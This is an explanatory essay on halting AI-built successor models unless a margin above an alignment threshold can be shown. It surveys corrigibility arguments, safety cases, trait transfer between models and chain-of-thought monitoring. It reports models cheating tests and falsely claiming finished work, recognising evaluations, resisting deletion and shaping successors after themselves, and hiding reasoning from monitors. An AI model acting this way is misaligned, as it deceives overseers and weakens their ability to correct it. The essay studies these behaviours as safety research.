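# Halting the development of AI-built successors when an alignment margin cannot be demonstrated

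## What the rule says and why it has been proposed

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. These systems write code, run experiments and suggest changes to how a new model learns. A successor is an AI system that an earlier one has largely designed or trained, and recursive self-improvement is a chain in which each system builds a more capable successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", though for half a century nobody had to decide whether to let one do so.

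Much of that decision depends on alignment, which is the degree to which a system does what its developers and overseers intend, including when nobody is watching. A badly aligned system that builds a successor may pass on its faults, and the successor may pass them on again in a worse form. A well aligned system may notice its faults and help people remove them, so that each generation improves on the last. If both can happen, there should be a minimum degree of alignment at which the chain corrects itself. This is the alignment threshold, and nobody knows where it is.

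The margin rule tells a developer how to act without that knowledge:

The rule applies when AI systems do much of the work of building the next AI system. Before each successor, the developer must show that the current system's alignment exceeds the alignment threshold by a sufficient margin. If the developer cannot, work on the successor stops.

Suppose a developer wants its model, N, to build a successor, N+1, by choosing the training data, writing the training code and grading early versions. The margin rule applies at a gate before this work starts. There the developer gathers test results, records of N's conduct on earlier projects, and whatever researchers can learn about its inner workings. The tests have found nothing alarming, but the researchers suspect that N can tell a test from real work, in which case clean results prove little. Although nobody has found a serious fault in N,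 the developer must halt because nobody has shown that N clears the threshold by a clear margin. It may still study and repair N, design better tests, and return to the gate with stronger evidence. If N passes, N+1 faces the same gate before it builds N+2.

Few authors have stated the whole rule, and the version above combines parts from several literatures. The threshold comes from essays about AI systems that accept correction, the gate comes from policies in which AI companies promise to stop under certain conditions, and the demand for a demonstration comes from safety engineering. People who contributed one part did not necessarily support the others, and the writer who contributed most to the threshold was arguing for optimism.

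### Where the threshold comes from

An AI system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and to help its overseers find and fix its faults. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the word very broadly, to describe a system that lets people switch it off and also keeps them informed, leaves them in effective control of their resources, and makes sure that later AI systems go on doing all this.

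The argument depends on that last item. Christiano observes that an agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its own preferences. If those preferences are a slightly distorted version of what people want, its successors will keep the distortion or drift further. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would like the approximation to get better. So it builds a successor with a better approximation, and that successor has the same reason to improve on it.

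Developers therefore need only get "close enough" to the target. Christiano contrasts two pictures of a chain of AI systems. In one, a person walks on a balance beam and can fall off at any moment. In the other, the person walks along the bottom of a ravine, and the slopes guide them back after a misstep. The ravine stands for a basin of attraction, the range of starting points from which successive systems move towards good alignment. The alignment threshold is the lower edge of this range.

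Christiano also thinks developers can get into the basin without much difficulty. A system doesn't need a detailed theory of human values to predict that a person who presses the off button wants the machine off, or that people object to lies. Such predictions should become more reliable as systems become smarter.

He attaches several warnings that matter for the rule. He calls the argument "not at all formal" and warns that some small changes to an agent would still make it lose its corrigibility. Training can instil corrigible behaviour that fails in unfamiliar situations, as any learned behaviour can. He also treats separately agents that accept correction only because it happens to serve values they share with the overseer. If those values diverge even slightly, overseer and agent become adversaries. This is awkward for the rule, since such an agent and a robustly corrigible one could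 behave identically in every test the developer runs.

The rule requires a margin, and not only proof that N is inside the basin, because building a successor is itself a disturbance. Christiano's walker stays in the ravine only as long as no step carries it to a different part of the landscape. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* gives three conditions for being in the basin: the AI must be willing to change its goals, the process of changing them must aim at what people want, and repeated changes must make net progress without leaving the basin on the way. A system just inside the edge can meet the first two conditions and still leave the basin through one bad step. The post adds that aligning an AI system is a large and difficult research project, which the AI and its human colleagues must be good enough to carry out. On this account, a well-meaning N that lacks the skill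 might leave the basin by accident.

### The lake and the ocean

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks the basin picture encourages false comfort. He gives the analogy of a shipbuilder who tests ships on a lake. The early ships leak, drag, or handle badly under load, and the builder fixes each fault as it appears. But the customer wants a ship that will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the visible faults are fixed, the builder can learn nothing more from testing on the lake, and most of the difficulty remains.

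Gillen argues that developers test AI systems under milder conditions than the systems will later face. During testing, a system controls little, has learned little on the job, and has not thought about how to improve itself. Later, it might help run ten large research projects, redesign parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and reflect at length on why it does what it does. Earlier tests would miss a fault that appears only under those conditions. The usual repair in machine learning makes the problem harder. Engineers train against the bad behaviour they have seen and it goes away, but they cannot tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the tests. A corrigible system would willingly help, but it can only speculate about the most important changes to come, much as its developers do.

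Gillen concludes that development along this path is "near guaranteed to fail". This is among the stronger claims in AI forecasting, but the support for it is slender. It rests on a gut-level estimate, which he reached by imagining the internals of machines that nobody has built and counting the hidden faults they could have. He concedes that searching for possible faults may inflate the estimated risk. When a reader asked why a system could not notice a problem as it arises and report it while still aligned with its overseers, he replied that this can happen, but that most of the cases he has in mind are more abrupt.

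Clean test results are still poor evidence of how a system will behave in conditions the tests do not reproduce. This weaker claim is the one that matters when deciding whether development may continue.

The shipbuilder in the story can solve his problem with a margin. He makes a conservative guess at the worst waves, infers how strong each component must be, and tests the components one by one. He can do this because he has some theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen argues that AI developers have no such theory. If he is right, they cannot say how much surplus alignment would be enough, and the margin rule, applied honestly, would halt them at every gate until the science improves. Gillen would not object to that. He describes the choice as either carrying on or stopping until engineers can build corrigibility that withstands the change of conditions. The second option is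 close to the margin rule, but without the repeated gate.

A more hopeful view than Gillen's appeared more than three years earlier, in a comment on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). That piece raised a different worry about Christiano's argument, which was that human overseers may hold distorted values, so a system that converges on their wishes may converge on their mistakes. The commenter replied that a broad basin probably does exist for builders who take appropriate care, but that it is "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions".

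The commenter's example of care is a system that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its current best guess at what counts as a mistake. If that guess starts out good enough, the system removes errors faster than it introduces them, so it could recover from many wrong beliefs about particular human values. An error in the guess itself would be much more dangerous, because every other correction depends on it.

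This seems right, and Christiano had already allowed for it when he wrote that the task is to keep likely successors in the part of the landscape that resembles a ravine. But Gillen can still reply that nobody knows which directions are thin or whether training pushes systems along them. The post's author was not reassured either, and doubted that humanity would be careful enough. Under the margin rule, a single alignment score could mislead, because N might have plenty of room in one respect and almost none in another. Any formal definition of the margin has to account for such differences.

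### Danger found, or safety not shown

The 2022 post ends with the question of how sure AI builders need to be about the basin to count as having done the right thing. The answer depends a good deal on what happens when they are not sure.

Under the margin rule, a developer halts when it has failed to show that the system is safe enough, whether or not anyone has found something wrong. Company commitments often use a different trigger, the discovery of a dangerous capability. Developers name the capability in advance, test for it, and stop or add safeguards when they find it. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

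The two triggers may well agree when the evidence is clear, but they differ when it is unclear. Under a capability trigger, work continues unless someone who wants a halt produces the finding. The margin rule moves the burden of proof from the critic to the developer, so work stops unless someone who wants to continue can demonstrate the margin. A few inconclusive tests, like those on model N, therefore allow work to proceed under a capability trigger but are a reason to halt it under the margin rule.

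Unclear evidence is already a problem in practice. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they also thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. Nearly four months later, reviewers with unusual access still could not say for certain whether the models had met a capability trigger.

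The case for moving the burden of proof to developers rests partly on the fact that they hold the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the reviewers a great deal of internal material, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but an outsider would struggle to prove danger from what remained, while the developer would still have the full evidence.

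The argument against the rule is that nobody can say what developers would have to show to satisfy it. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, describes a working group that tried to list specific, achievable conditions for proceeding with recursive self-improvement. It met in October 2026 at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet over two sessions. Their conditions ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems, and included an assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer believes the participants' conditions differed because they were picturing different futures. Some imagined a faster version of present AI, some an AI that runs factories and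 robots, and some an AI whose thinking people could no longer follow.

This is a serious difficulty. If no possible evidence could satisfy the standard, the margin rule is in effect a ban, and its defenders should say so. Two sessions and a spreadsheet are not enough to show that the standard is impossible to meet, but the participants did not reach agreement even though most of them were sympathetic to caution.

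The margin rule applies only when AI systems do much of the work of building the next system, so a developer who adopts it still needs to measure capabilities to find out whether the rule applies.

### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is for August, up from about 1 percent in March. Here, "leads" means that Claude does most of a task while a human researcher supervises.

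Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*, describes how the company arrived at the number. One Claude agent picked out roughly 15,000 research tasks from internal messages and documents. Another examined how the work on each task had gone, and a third rated the AI's contribution on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. No task in August reached full autonomy. The exact percentage deserves little weight because Claude was rating Claude's work from records that Anthropic holds, but a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is hard to explain by generous rating alone.

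Other company figures are weaker evidence. In June Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into its production codebase, and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear, and volume of code is a poor proxy for research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as saying it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, but that doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research its models do today.

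METR's assessment is the best outside check so far, though it covers only Anthropic. Its researchers worked with the company for eleven weeks, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. They estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with high uncertainty. Humans still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

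METR also drew on interviews and informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, while progress had roughly doubled. The two numbers measure different things, so self-reported productivity should not be read as the pace of research.

METR's own estimate may also be too high. The index behind it consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger. METR's wider range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. Because of the redactions, readers must take more than usual on trust, a drawback that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a response that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development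 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

Anthropic changed its answer in November on whether the pace had doubled in the sense of its policy, and older statements that it had seen no sustained doubling are out of date. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that reports a model's tests and risks), Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had determined the threshold to be met. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The card concerns one model, while the determination rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR had read the evidence similarly, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that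 the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked to her as if it had already been crossed.

Anthropic has therefore declared a capability threshold met based on a forecast, earlier than a strict reading of its current models would require. The declaration is about speed, but a developer deciding whether to proceed would also need to know how well aligned the models doing this work are. Neither Claude's 26 percent nor METR's 1.9 measures that.

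## Measuring a margin over an unknown threshold

To pass a gate, a developer has to say how far its system is above the alignment threshold, but nobody has a unit for that distance. A toy model can still show what the developer would need to know.

### A toy model

Suppose that a single number, a, describes a system's alignment on a scale from 0 to 1, and that T is the alignment threshold on the same scale. Suppose also that a successor's alignment depends only on where its predecessor stood:

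next a = a + k(a − T)

The constant k sets how strongly each generation corrects or magnifies what it inherits. All the numbers in this toy model are made up, and nobody has fitted it to a real AI system.

Let k be 0.5 and the threshold T be 0.70. A system at 0.72 is 0.02 above the threshold, so its successor gains half of that and reaches 0.73. That successor is 0.03 above the threshold, so the next one reaches 0.745. A system that starts at 0.68 falls to 0.67 and then to 0.655. The two systems started 0.04 apart, a difference that would be hard to detect with any realistic test, but after two generations the gap is 0.09. The distance from the threshold grows by half with each generation, whether the first system starts above or below it.

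The margin is a − T, the system's alignment minus the threshold. Developers can estimate a by testing the system, even if the estimate is poor. T is harder to estimate, because the direct method would be to start many chains of successors from different values of a and see which ones went wrong. With powerful systems, that is what the margin rule is supposed to prevent.

### How uncertainty eats into the margin

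Structural engineers face a problem of the same shape. A beam's strength varies, the load on it varies too, and the beam fails if the load exceeds the strength. Engineers summarise the danger with a reliability index, which is the expected surplus of strength divided by the uncertainty in that surplus. For the alignment margin it would be:

index = (mean a − mean T) / √(variance of a + variance of T)

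The means are the developer's best estimates. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far an estimate might be off. If the errors are normally distributed, an index of 1 means a 16% chance that the true margin is negative, and an index of 2 means about a 2% chance.

Take a developer whose best estimates are 0.85 for a and 0.70 for T, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10. The variances add up to 0.0125, whose square root is 0.112. Dividing the apparent margin of 0.15 by 0.112 gives an index of 1.34, or about a 9% chance that the system is really below the threshold. The developer can then try to improve either estimate:

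| | Error in a | Error in T | Index | Chance of a negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.34 | about 9% |
| Much better tests of the system | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.49 | about 7% |
| Better knowledge of the threshold | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.12 | about 2% |

While the threshold T is this poorly known, making the tests of the model five times as precise barely reduces the chance. Even perfect knowledge of a would leave it just under 7%, whereas halving the error in T would cut it to about 2%.

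The developer could also try to raise a itself. With the original errors, its best estimate of a would have to reach 0.96 to bring the chance down to 1%, and about 1.05 to bring it down to one in a thousand. The second figure is above the scale's maximum of 1, partly because a bell curve for T puts a little probability above 1. It still shows that when the threshold is poorly known, even the highest possible estimate of a can leave too small a margin.

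The formula probably understates the risk because it treats the two errors as independent. A team that misunderstands how AI systems correct themselves might well both overrate its system and underrate the threshold. A correlation of −0.5 between the errors raises the 9% to about 13%. A more basic problem is that a real developer would have to justify the 0.10 for T, and at present could only guess it. The index is useful for finding out which uncertainty matters most, but reporting the 9% to a board as a measured risk would be a misuse of it.

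### Margins in other fields

The oldest way to set a margin is the safety factor. An engineer estimates the greatest load a beam will carry and designs it to hold, say, twice as much. The surplus covers whatever the calculation left out, such as a weak batch of steel or a larger crowd than expected. Engineers can choose a sensible factor because they have tested many beams to failure and studied structures that collapsed.

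Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because their makers are not allowed to test the finished product. The United States stopped test explosions in 1992. According to the National Academies, the directors of the three weapons laboratories must report to the government in writing each year on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing. In 2001 the laboratories began to support those judgements with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The agency in charge of the stockpile endorsed QMU as its main certification method, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

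A warhead works in stages, and each must perform well enough for the weapon to function. The laboratories identify the critical stages and work out what each one requires. They then estimate how far expected performance exceeds the requirement, and how uncertain that estimate is. A margin several times larger than its uncertainty is reassuring, while a margin about equal to its uncertainty is a warning. This is the same logic as the reliability index, applied to each stage.

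The laboratories have several advantages that AI developers lack. They have data from decades of real explosions, and the National Research Council examined how they use it in *Review of the DOE National Security Labs' Use of Archival Nuclear Test Data* (2009). They also have a theory of how a weapon fails. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* describes the version of QMU used at Lawrence Livermore, one of the three laboratories, as mainly an assessment of physics. Computer simulations provide further evidence, and are the focus of *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006). A warhead also changes little from year to year, apart from ageing and repairs, whereas an AI successor is new by definition.

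The method still has gaps. The National Academies judged it "sound and valuable" but found that the laboratories had not finished identifying the requirements and their margins, and that they still relied on expert judgement. A senior manager at Sandia, another of the laboratories, told the reviewers that quantifying uncertainty was "a goal at this point, not a reality". In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had reviewed how the laboratories using the method identified uncertainties as well as how they quantified them. Identifying uncertainties matters a great deal for AI, because the calculated risk leaves out any way of failing that nobody has listed.

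If people who understand the physics and hold the records of past explosions find measuring such a margin difficult, AI developers should not expect to do it soon. They have no records of failed chains of successors, but they do have a growing set of experiments on small models, in which one model trains another and researchers check what the second picked up from the first.

### What a successor inherits

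In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a student, a second copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

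This matters for the margin rule because a system like N may write training data for N+1. People could read every line of that data and still miss a fault that passes through it. One explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a constant direction, and a student that learns to imitate the numbers picks up the same shift. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students always learned this direction, even when the trait did not show in their answers.

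Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves compute by freezing a model and training a small add-on to it. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In one case, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the instructions it had trained with but 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before any training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher got its preference from an instruction.

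*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has since overturned the central part of this. Nief and colleagues had compared add-ons of all sizes at one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With 500,000 examples, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference. The training method therefore matters enormously, as Nief and colleagues claimed, but the effect is not an artefact of LoRA. Companies train on far more than 25,800 examples, so a reassuring result at that scale is of little use to them.

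In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give bad advice or bad critiques on medicine or sport. The teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers to 83.3% of test prompts on average. The researchers then trained student models on harmless prompts, filtering out any teacher answers that still looked misaligned. Students that imitated the remaining answers were misaligned 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The rate was 67.2% when the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. When the prompts were maths problems, it fell to between 24.5% and 31.8%, depending on the training method.

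More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a teacher model to cheat in a computer chess game that a player can win only by hacking. Students trained on that teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Another teacher had a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. The study used these behaviours as stand-ins for scheming and secret loyalties, which are hard to produce and measure reliably, so the 58.3% is not an estimate of how often scheming would spread.

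In all of Dubiński's experiments the student fell short of its teacher. If every generation did, faults would fade along the chain without intervention. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this over ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a model to prefer owls, used its number sequences to train a fresh copy of the original model, and repeated the step with each new student. The first model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, so after the first drop it shrank by roughly a tenth of its value per step. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the team chose two of its three chains based on how much of their data survived the filter.

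When the researchers removed the model's default instructions, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls entirely, but a probe of their internal activity still found the shift on every prompt. Pushing the untouched model in the same direction made it talk about owls again. A model can therefore retain a trait that does not show in its behaviour.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, a fault that grows. The researchers repeatedly retrained safe models on the models' own outputs, with a harmless cue added. On one benchmark of harmful requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% in one model and from 31% to 97% in another. The models remained as good at maths and following instructions, so a developer watching only performance would have missed the change. However, the training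 set was tiny and unusual, randomly chosen harmless prompts did not produce the effect, and the reported figures come from the stage of training at which misalignment was worst.

The trait probably faded in one kind of chain and got worse in the other because of the model each generation started from. Vo and colleagues used a fresh copy of the original model each time, which would have pulled the trait back towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues carried the altered model forward, so changes could accumulate. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. But if it is right, the threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the system, and a developer that changes the procedure between generations can no longer rely on its old estimate of T.

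Askin and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse, which gave the most encouraging result of the group. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back almost to the level of the original model, even through data unrelated to safety. The researchers suspect that the students' earlier safety training made recovery easier. The result is some evidence of a pull towards good alignment, but people had supplied the sound teacher, and no faulty model repaired itself.

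None of these teachers had any say in what kind of student to build, but N might have a good deal. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models to hold different ideas of what "I" refers to, such as their stored parameters, their model family, or their goal. Although the training text contained no preferences or intentions, models that identified with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete them. Given control over a successor, models that identified with something that can exist in several copies tended to choose to make it a continuation of themselves. The models only chose between written options and did not build anything, but Christiano's argument for corrigibility is based on the same concern that an agent will make successors like itself, including its faults.

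### Where the single number breaks down

The experiments suggest that alignment is not one quantity, although the toy model treats it as one. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment varied more with the task than with the subject. One student, whose teacher had learned to write bad summaries about sport, gave misaligned answers to 5% of prompts for medical tutoring and 20.8% of prompts for medical advice. Its average over four kinds of prompt was about 13%, which is not close to either rate. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for supervising models that improve themselves, accordingly keeps separate scores for the quality of a model's answers, its compliance with safety and format constraints, and its drift from the original model.

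A developer could similarly estimate a separate margin for each property that self-correction depends on. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* suggests candidates such as an AI's willingness to change its goals and its competence at alignment research, either of which could fall short on its own. If one shortfall is enough to take the system out of the basin, whether it stays there depends on the smallest margin, not the average. Even if each of five independent margins has only a 2% chance of being negative, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is.

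The threshold may also move as systems become more capable. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* implies that it should fall. According to that post, a sufficiently intelligent system will work out that people made it, that they make mistakes, and that they would want those mistakes corrected, so the basin is "moderately large". The post cites GPT-4's sensible answer to a mildly leading question as a sign that the model was already inside the basin. That is thin evidence, because a model can describe what people want without being disposed to do it, and the post says that the system has to care. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide some evidence against a falling threshold. In models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the decline became more severe as size increased.

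If the threshold does rise, being just above it is not enough. Suppose the toy system starts at 0.72 and T rises by 0.03 with each generation. The successor reaches 0.73, but so does the threshold, leaving no margin. The next generation is still at 0.73, while the threshold is at 0.76. To keep its margin m, a chain must gain at least as much from self-correction, km, as it loses to the rising threshold. With k at 0.5, m must be at least 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06. This gives one precise meaning to "sufficient" in the margin rule, and it is a reason to require a margin even from a developer whose measurements are perfect. But it also adds two more unknown quantities, k and the speed at which T rises.

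Finally, there may be no basin, as some critics of the idea suspect. Then T does not exist, and every figure in the table above is meaningless, because the formula assumes a threshold exists. A developer can include this possibility in its risk estimate. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that no basin exists, the 9% risk in the example becomes 27%. Halving the error in T would then lower the total only to about 21%, and no refinement of either estimate could bring it below 20%. That would require evidence that chains of AI systems do correct themselves.

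There is very little of that so far. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents started with different written values, such as openness or conservation, and could revise them as they worked. The spread between the best and worst average scores was a third as wide as it had been with fixed values. But the scores measured performance on programming problems, and on a first reading the revised values had become longer and more specific to the task. The agents were converging on what helped them write better programs, which need not be what their developers would want a successor to value.

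## What evidence could show the margin

Engineers often have to argue that a plant or an aircraft is safe enough to operate before anyone has observed it over a full working life. They do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated activity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and that carmakers and healthcare providers have since taken them up. The safety case is the most developed format for the kind of demonstration the margin rule requires.

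A safety case begins with a claim precise enough that it could be shown to be false, such as "Model N may choose the training data and write the training code for N+1, with these permissions and under this supervision." "Model N is safe" is too vague. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and explains why it follows if they all hold. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence bears on it. The developer then lists doubts, which are ways the evidence could be sound and the claim still false. The developer answers the doubts it can, and someone responsible for the risk decides whether to accept those that remain.

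For model N, a bare sketch might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| N does not covertly work against its overseers | Behavioural tests, inspection of internal activity | N may behave well because it recognises the tests |
| People would notice a fault that N introduced into N+1 | Monitoring of N's reasoning, review of its code and data | Some traits pass through data that looks harmless |
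| N is skilled enough at alignment research to avoid accidental damage | Its results on earlier research tasks | Nobody can reliably check the hardest tasks |
| People will be able to judge N+1 before it builds N+2 | New tests, prepared in advance | Methods that worked on N may fail on a more capable system |

The margin rule would also require the developer to show that each claim holds with room to spare, because one shortfall may take the chain out of the basin.

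Feakins and colleagues think AI developers and alignment researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. AI safety cases mostly start when the model is finished, and developers argue that it is safe to release because they looked for problems and found none. In one published example, a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can end in "paper safety", where the safety case is just a formality for approving a decision.

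Their alternative covers the system's whole life. They sketch a case about two hazards, one of which is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well to hide other aims. For each hazard, the developer has to show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

The criticism is fair, especially at a gate, where N+1 does not exist yet and so cannot be tested. Any case for building it has to rely on how N was built and how the developer will run the next project. But careful design decisions reassure aircraft engineers because they know which decisions keep aircraft in the air. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no comparable body of standards from which to derive safety requirements. Nobody can yet say which training decisions reliably produce an aligned model, so a complete record of careful decisions is weaker evidence here than in aerospace.

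### What clean tests can prove

Behavioural tests, which put a model in a situation and record what it does, are good at finding faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two company figures from coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the job in 29% of samples. Results like these establish a fault on those tasks, but results that show no fault are harder to interpret.

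Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it faces a certain kind of situation. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p to find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. The answer is about 3/n, so they call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

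A model that fails once in a thousand tasks would fail about 15 times in the roughly 15,000 research tasks that Anthropic examined for its figures on Claude's contribution. If a single act of sabotage in N+1's training code could do lasting damage, the developer might want to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, which would take 3 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and produces 100 variations of each, it has run 3,000 tests, but a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the rest. In the worst case the evidence is worth little more than 30 trials, and the bound rises to 10%.

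More importantly, the rule covers only situations like those in the tests, which is the same problem as in Gillen's lake example. Three thousand clean sessions of fixing small bugs provide very little evidence about what N would do if it controlled its successor's training data.

Clean trials are weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being evaluated, which METR calls evaluation awareness. Suppose N recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials are then evidence of its ordinary conduct, and the bound weakens from 0.1% to 1%. If N recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. A real developer would not know what share of tests the model recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

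Models' ability to recognize tests also casts doubt on apparent improvements. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that a training method had cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The same drop could appear whether a model had become less inclined to scheme or better at spotting tests for scheming. The second kind of model would be more dangerous, since its developers would have less reason to watch it.

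### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers have people or other AI systems read it for signs of trouble. Unlike a behavioural test, it can reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out, or show that a model did the right thing for the wrong reason.

All of this depends on monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

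OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessors. It reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in the model's system card, quoted by Gizmodo. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present made it shorten its written reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI told Axios, for *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company had not intended this.

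The trade news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score makes the reasoning weaker evidence, because text that a model can adjust at will is a poorer guide to what drives its behaviour, though Forkast describes the change as an improvement. Forkast also reports that when testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases.

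OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do but are weak evidence of what it tends to do. OpenAI's alignment evaluations suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which the company counted in favour of release.

The better alignment score and the loss of monitorability are hard to treat separately, because a model can do better on every alignment test and still be further from passing the gate. In the earlier toy example, the best estimate of the system's alignment was 0.85 with an error of 0.05, and the chance of a negative margin was about 9%. Suppose the next model scores 0.88, but the developer can see less of how it reaches its answers, so the error grows to 0.15. If the estimate of the threshold stays the same, the index falls from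 1.34 to 1.00 and the chance of a negative margin rises to 16%.

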